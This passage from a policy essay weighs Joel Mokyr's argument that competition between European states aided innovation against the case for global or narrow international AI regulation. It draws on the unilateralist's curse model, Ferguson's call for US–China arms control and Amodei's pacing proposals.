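He gave that account in *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2023), a commentary for Bocconi University's policy institute. New technologies often "bite back", with harmful effects nobody expected. Lead in petrol, for example, stopped engines from knocking but turned out to be highly toxic. Scientists can at least estimate how likely various outcomes of climate change are, but Mokyr wrote that they cannot do this for AI because "we simply don't know enough". He nevertheless found it hard to see how AI could threaten humanity's existence as thermonuclear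 bombs do. But if we know too little to estimate AI's side effects, we can't confidently dismiss the worst ones.

Mokyr's own worry in the commentary was that autocrats and criminals would misuse AI for surveillance, theft and sowing chaos, and that every new safeguard would prompt them to look for a way around it. He wrote that if this permanently destroyed people's trust in institutions and sources of information, it might destroy democratic civil society.

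### Who will control AI?

In the Nobel Prize interview, Mokyr said the effects of a major invention depend less on the invention than on the people who use it. He was concerned about this with AI and asked, "who is going to control AI? Who is going to regulate it?" He did not answer either question.

Mokyr told Marketplace that earlier technological changes were slow enough for institutions to adjust, but that institutions will fall behind if the technology changes very quickly. Better technology would then give more power to people who are likely to misuse it. In the lecture he compared this to evolution, in which species can adapt if their environment changes slowly enough, but sudden shocks can cause mass extinctions.

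In November 2026, Mokyr appeared on *Capitalisn't*, a podcast hosted by the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean. According to the introduction to the episode, *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, he fears for the institutions around AI more than he fears the technology. Mokyr called the investment in AI "something of a speculative bubble", though not an abnormal one. He expects a reckoning, according to the introduction, but still wants progress to speed up because ageing populations and climate change are urgent problems.

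These two positions are in tension. If institutions are already struggling to adapt, faster progress gives them less time. Mokyr's case for speed holds only if AI prevents more harm from ageing and climate change than it causes through misuse and disruption. He may be right, but this cannot be established from the earlier technologies he studied, because by his own account they arrived slowly enough for institutions to cope.

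Mokyr wants faster progress, but he does not oppose all regulation. In the 2023 commentary he wrote that a company has no incentive to fix harm it spreads over a large population, so regulators or courts have to compel it. He also said on *Capitalisn't* that the "power centers" in AI worry him a great deal. This fits his second condition for innovation, that nobody should have too much power in the market for ideas, and it suggests that a few dominant companies could be a problem even in a world of many states.

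### Climate agreements and AI treaties

Mokyr has discussed fragmentation and AI in the same lecture and some of the same interviews, but has treated them separately. He does not endorse or reject a global AI regulator, an AI treaty or a pause in development in any of these appearances or essays. In a February 2026 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth*, Mokyr observed that Europe has remained fragmented "until the present day", but AI did not come up. In his 1993 warning about a world government, he discussed laws and institutions in general and did not mention rules for a single technology.

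His more recent remarks on climate change show what he expects from global agreements. In 2024 he told Fuster and Bachmann that he had become less optimistic about problems that require states to cooperate, and mentioned that rich countries were failing to persuade poor ones to cut emissions. By December 2025 he was gloomier. He said in the Nobel Prize interview that the world could either agree to phase out fossil fuels or invent ways to live on a changed planet, and that the political solution was "fading away further". He thought COP30, that year's United Nations climate conference in Brazil, had achieved nothing. He said the world would have to rely on technology instead, and that AI gives humanity "a chance".

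Mokyr made a similar point at the end of the published version of his Nobel lecture, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes. Scientists can produce the knowledge needed to adapt to climate change and ageing, he wrote, but public and private institutions might not recognise the danger in time.

A reader could infer that Mokyr would expect an AI treaty to fail too and would put more faith in technical safeguards, but there are reasons to be cautious about this inference. Expecting an agreement to fail is different from opposing it, and Mokyr seems to regret the failure of the climate talks. An AI treaty would also need fewer parties to be effective, because far fewer countries can build the most advanced AI than emit greenhouse gases. Global agreements sometimes work, even on the planet-wide harms that Mokyr considers harder to deal with. In the 2023 commentary, Mokyr counted chlorofluorocarbons,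 the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, among these harms. Governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Industry had developed substitutes, so the political and technological solutions worked together.

Mokyr's distinction between local and global damage may be more relevant to AI than his pessimism about climate talks. He wrote that national and city governments can usually repair local damage on their own, even when it is expensive, but that global damage requires many states to act together. He did not say which kind AI would cause. National regulation may be enough if the damage is mostly local, but if it is global, his reasoning implies that states will need to cooperate and will find it hard to do so.

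## Does the argument count against global rules for AI?

Mokyr has taken no position on a global AI regulator, but readers can easily turn his history into a case against one. In his account, Europe kept innovating because no authority could suppress an idea everywhere. A single regime with binding rules everywhere companies could build advanced AI would have that kind of power over AI.

### Who reasons this way?

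In an essay for *The National Interest* about the 2025 prize, Yang and Davis cite Mokyr and apply the laureates' work to the AI race between the United States and China. They warn that societies that suppress experimentation or isolate themselves risk stagnation. This is advice about how a country should treat its own innovators, and a government could follow it and still sign a treaty against AI-designed pathogens.

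Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, makes a similar argument from a wider range of history. According to an article in Science|Business, his book *How Progress Ends* argues that persecuted thinkers in Europe could escape to another country, while those in early modern China could not. In an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025), Frey draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners lack essential local knowledge. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik but missed the computer revolution. Its centrally run electronics hub at Zelenograd left much less room for experiment than Silicon Valley.

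Frey worries mainly about the Communist Party's control of Chinese companies and the dominance of a few large firms in America. He also thinks that putting inventions to wide use takes more centralisation than inventing them. His evidence suggests that central control can hinder innovation, but it has little bearing on rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### The case against a single regime

The strongest argument one can build from this material runs as follows:

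- Regulators make mistakes, and companies sometimes capture them, so that the rules come to serve the companies.
- When jurisdictions have different rules, developers can leave a badly run one, and everyone can compare the results.
- A single regulatory regime would leave developers with nowhere to go and regulators with nothing to compare.
- Its mistakes would therefore tend to persist.

The argument applies even if regulators mean well. Suppose a global regulator wrongly banned an AI system for diagnosing cancer. Some patients would die unnecessarily, but no country would have the survival figures to prove it, because none would be allowed to use the system.

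The point about capture supports the argument less than it seems to, because competition between governments can also lead to capture. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how companies can capture regulators by playing governments off against each other. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light rules. The companies brought well-paid jobs, which gave Ireland more reason to please them, while other EU members bore some of the harm. The option of going abroad, which protected Galileo's work from the Inquisition, can also help a company weaken rules that protect the public.

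Power could also become concentrated without a global regulator. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI may replace many of the people who help run large organisations. Fewer people could then direct larger organisations. Anyone who opposes a global regulator because it would be too powerful should worry about this too.

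### When one permission is enough

The earlier arithmetic about ten rulers and a banned book also applies to a technology. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that ten authorities decide independently and each has a 0.8 probability of blocking the technology. The probability that at least one permits it is then 0.89, compared with 0.2 under a single authority that is just as strict.

With states divided, the ban has a 0.89 probability of failing. That is good if the technology is a useful heresy, like Galileo's astronomy, but dangerous if it is a method for making a pathogen that could kill people everywhere.

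With only two authorities, the chance that at least one permits the technology is 0.36. The chance also falls if the authorities influence one another. If all ten follow a common decision half the time and decide independently the other half, the chance is about 0.55. If they always decide together, it is 0.2 again.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study the danger in this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts if the action seems to do more good than harm. The most optimistic member decides the outcome, so the group acts too often, and larger groups do so more often.

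In their model, the action has a true value V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N agents estimates this value with a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If V* is negative, the probability p that one agent wrongly thinks the action worthwhile, and the probability P that at least one of them does, are:

p = 1 − F(−V*)

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies the model to a harmful technology with a value of −1 and a beneficial one with a value of +1. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

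| Independent authorities | Chance that all block the beneficial technology | Chance that at least one permits the harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 50% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 82% |

In this model, adding a second authority provides most of the protection for good technologies. Going from two to ten protects them only slightly more, but the harmful technology's chance of being released rises from 29 to 82 percent. Having more than two authorities is useful if each is prejudiced against anything new. In the earlier example of such prejudice, even a useful heresy had only a 36 percent chance of being allowed with two authorities.

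This difference may explain why the same arrangement could have been good for early modern science and bad for some kinds of AI. Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much of human progress came from people who defied authority. They reply that people before the Enlightenment were probably too reluctant to disagree with the Church, so the curse may have helped by offsetting that reluctance. The reluctance is weaker now, and scientists win prizes for originality.

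National laws do not solve the problem, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it. But the paper also describes the opposite danger. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, the most pessimistic government can block an agreement that would benefit everyone.

### The case for coordination

The historian Niall Ferguson accepts that competition between states helped Europe. In *Civilization* (2011) he listed it first among the reasons for the West's rise. Yet in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) he calls for arms control between the United States and China. He describes two races, one between a handful of AI companies and one between the two superpowers, and thinks neither is meaningfully regulated.

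Ferguson's main example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to eighteen months. Ferguson fears that China, while it is behind, might act first to avoid a disastrous cyberattack, perhaps by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. He wants the United States and China to stop such models from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s.

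He argues that China needs an agreement now because it is behind, but in the precedent he cites, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. A government that is behind may fear an attack and still refuse an agreement that would make its disadvantage permanent.

The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a column syndicated from the *Financial Times*, builds on Ferguson's paper and calls for a US–China disarmament treaty. It also argues on democratic grounds that everyone has a right to a say in how society manages a dangerous technology. The columnist still expects regulation to fail, but this is a prediction about politics and does not support the view that a treaty would be harmful if governments could agree on one.

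### How AI differs from a banned book

Publishing Galileo's *Dialogo* in Strasbourg put nobody in Rome in physical danger. The Inquisition objected to what people might believe, and readers could judge the book for themselves. A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen can harm people whatever they believe. An article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that rival AI blocs would be less safe because companies train models in one country and deploy them in another, and the harms also cross borders. China has an interest in opposing American technology controls, but the point about borders is sound. It does not apply to every use of AI, since a biased hiring system in Colorado mainly harms people who apply for jobs there.

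Early modern Europe also had many more places to print a book than the world has places to build the most advanced AI. Ferguson calls the United States and China a "duopoly", so the first example's figure for two authorities, 0.36, fits the present better than its figure for ten. An agreement between two governments would be easier to reach than one between dozens, but it would also remove most of the options for going elsewhere.

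Some parts of an AI project can leave a country more easily than others. Researchers can move abroad if another country will admit them. A data centre is much harder to move, and Lancieri and colleagues note that evading rules is costly for companies that depend on large physical assets a government can seize. A finished model is easier to move, like Galileo's manuscript, because anyone with the files can copy them across a border. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling the training of a large model than of recalling one whose files are already public.

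Companies can sometimes choose where to do legally risky work. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, while offering the service in Europe. Governments respond by extending their laws beyond their borders. The EU's AI Act can apply to a company anywhere in the world if its system affects the European market. The Pope could not control a printer in Leiden this way, because the printer had plenty of Protestant customers.

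Competition also works differently with AI. A prince who sheltered a heretic gained prestige and perhaps some advice, whereas a government that loosens its AI rules may gain a military lead, which pressures its rivals to loosen theirs. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of advanced models, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way" of that. He signed a weaker version in June. If fear of falling behind leads every government to remove the same safeguards, the world will have many regulators but little of the variety that makes having many useful. An essay in Foreign Policy In Focus draws a similar warning from early modern Europe. It says that Europe's internal competition turned outward into geopolitical conflict, and it calls for multilateral AI governance. Mokyr's own knife-edge warning is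 consistent with that reading.

### One regime or a few narrow agreements?

The argument from Europe is much stronger against a single regime for all AI than against an agreement on specific dangers. A regulator with power over every AI system could suppress a medical tool, an unpopular chatbot or a new research method. A treaty to stop AI from helping people build biological weapons would leave governments free to disagree about all of these. Mistakes in the treaty would still be hard to escape, but they would affect fewer uses of AI.

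Scientists have coordinated in this limited way before. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on one technique, recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in February 1975, agreed on safety guidelines and resumed the work. But they were not running companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and their governments did not think national security depended on finishing first.

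The United States and China have begun with an even more modest step. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel could help prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis. It does not stop either country from building anything, so Mokyr's argument gives no reason to oppose it.

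Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of development and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own.

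Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports coordination with China but wants to keep the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. These aims may conflict, since China has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back. But easing the controls could help China catch up before anyone has agreed on safety rules.

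Amodei's plan would leave other countries free to write different laws, and the United States could learn from them. But his company, Anthropic, would be subject to the American law, so the worry about capture applies. Rules that Anthropic can easily meet might be much harder for a new competitor to meet. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

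A narrow agreement on AI may also be hard to keep narrow. A model that can find flaws in software is useful both to attackers and to the engineers who repair the flaws, and Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations access to Mythos for defence. A rule against all such models would stop both uses. To allow the defensive use, negotiators would have to restrict who may use a model or what they may do with it, and either would require more supervision than counting missiles. The more supervision a treaty requires, the closer it comes to creating the general regulator that Mokyr's argument counts against.

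### Fragmentation as a cost to companies

Businesses often complain about fragmentation, but they usually mean regulatory fragmentation, in which differing rules raise the cost of serving several jurisdictions. It often accompanies the political fragmentation Mokyr describes, but people draw opposite lessons from the two.

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, calls regulatory fragmentation "a tax on experimentation" in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*. All 50 American states introduced AI legislation in 2025 and adopted roughly 100 measures. Laye argues that companies must either build the strictest state's rules into every product or offer different products in different states. He also cites Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours "permissionless innovation", which means allowing experiments unless they pose a concrete, near-term threat. Laye therefore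 wants federal law to override the state rules.

This is closer to Matthew Boulton's complaint about making engines for only three counties than to Galileo's problem with the Inquisition. Mokyr wanted a market for ideas larger than any one authority's territory. State rules that split up the national market shrink the market for ideas, while a federal law that replaces them enlarges the authority's territory. His argument counts against both, and which matters more depends on how costly the differences between state rules are and how likely Congress is to get the rules wrong.

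Colorado, one of Laye's own examples, shows what the states can contribute. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, found it difficult to implement and began to consider repeal or delay. Other states could learn from this without repeating it. If Congress had passed the same law, companies across the country would have faced the difficulty at once.

The federal government has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year bar on state AI rules from a larger bill. While the bar was still in the bill, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold wrote in ProMarket that such measures brought American policy closer to the AI industry's commercial interests. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to prevent states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to regulate it. Together, these steps would leave one national market with few rules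 specific to AI. Someone can reasonably support that, but the argument for it is an argument for less regulation and has little to do with Mokyr's argument for many independent authorities.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Parekh now expects "a federal floor, not a ceiling", meaning minimum standards that states could make stricter. This would keep some room for experiment, but also some of the cost of complying with different rules.

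Frey told Science|Business that the EU has the "worst of both worlds". Regulatory differences between member states still keep companies from growing easily across borders, while the EU's common rules leave those states little room to try different institutions, so the EU loses some of the benefits of political fragmentation.

Lancieri and colleagues expect the world to remain divided over AI rules, with "occasional bursts of cooperation". In their model, governments choose rules, companies comply, evade or leave, and governments respond. Countries harmonise their rules when the cost of having different ones outweighs their disagreements. Lancieri and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen globally for AI, because governments regard it as vital to their security, but groups of friendly countries may align their rules to gain a larger market. The model organises historical examples and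 gives no probabilities. The US–China incident channel fits the prediction only in part, since it links the two main rivals and does not harmonise their rules.

Lancieri and colleagues say that broad harmonisation would require something like a growing consensus that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. Xi and Trump, who met in September, do not share such a view. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).
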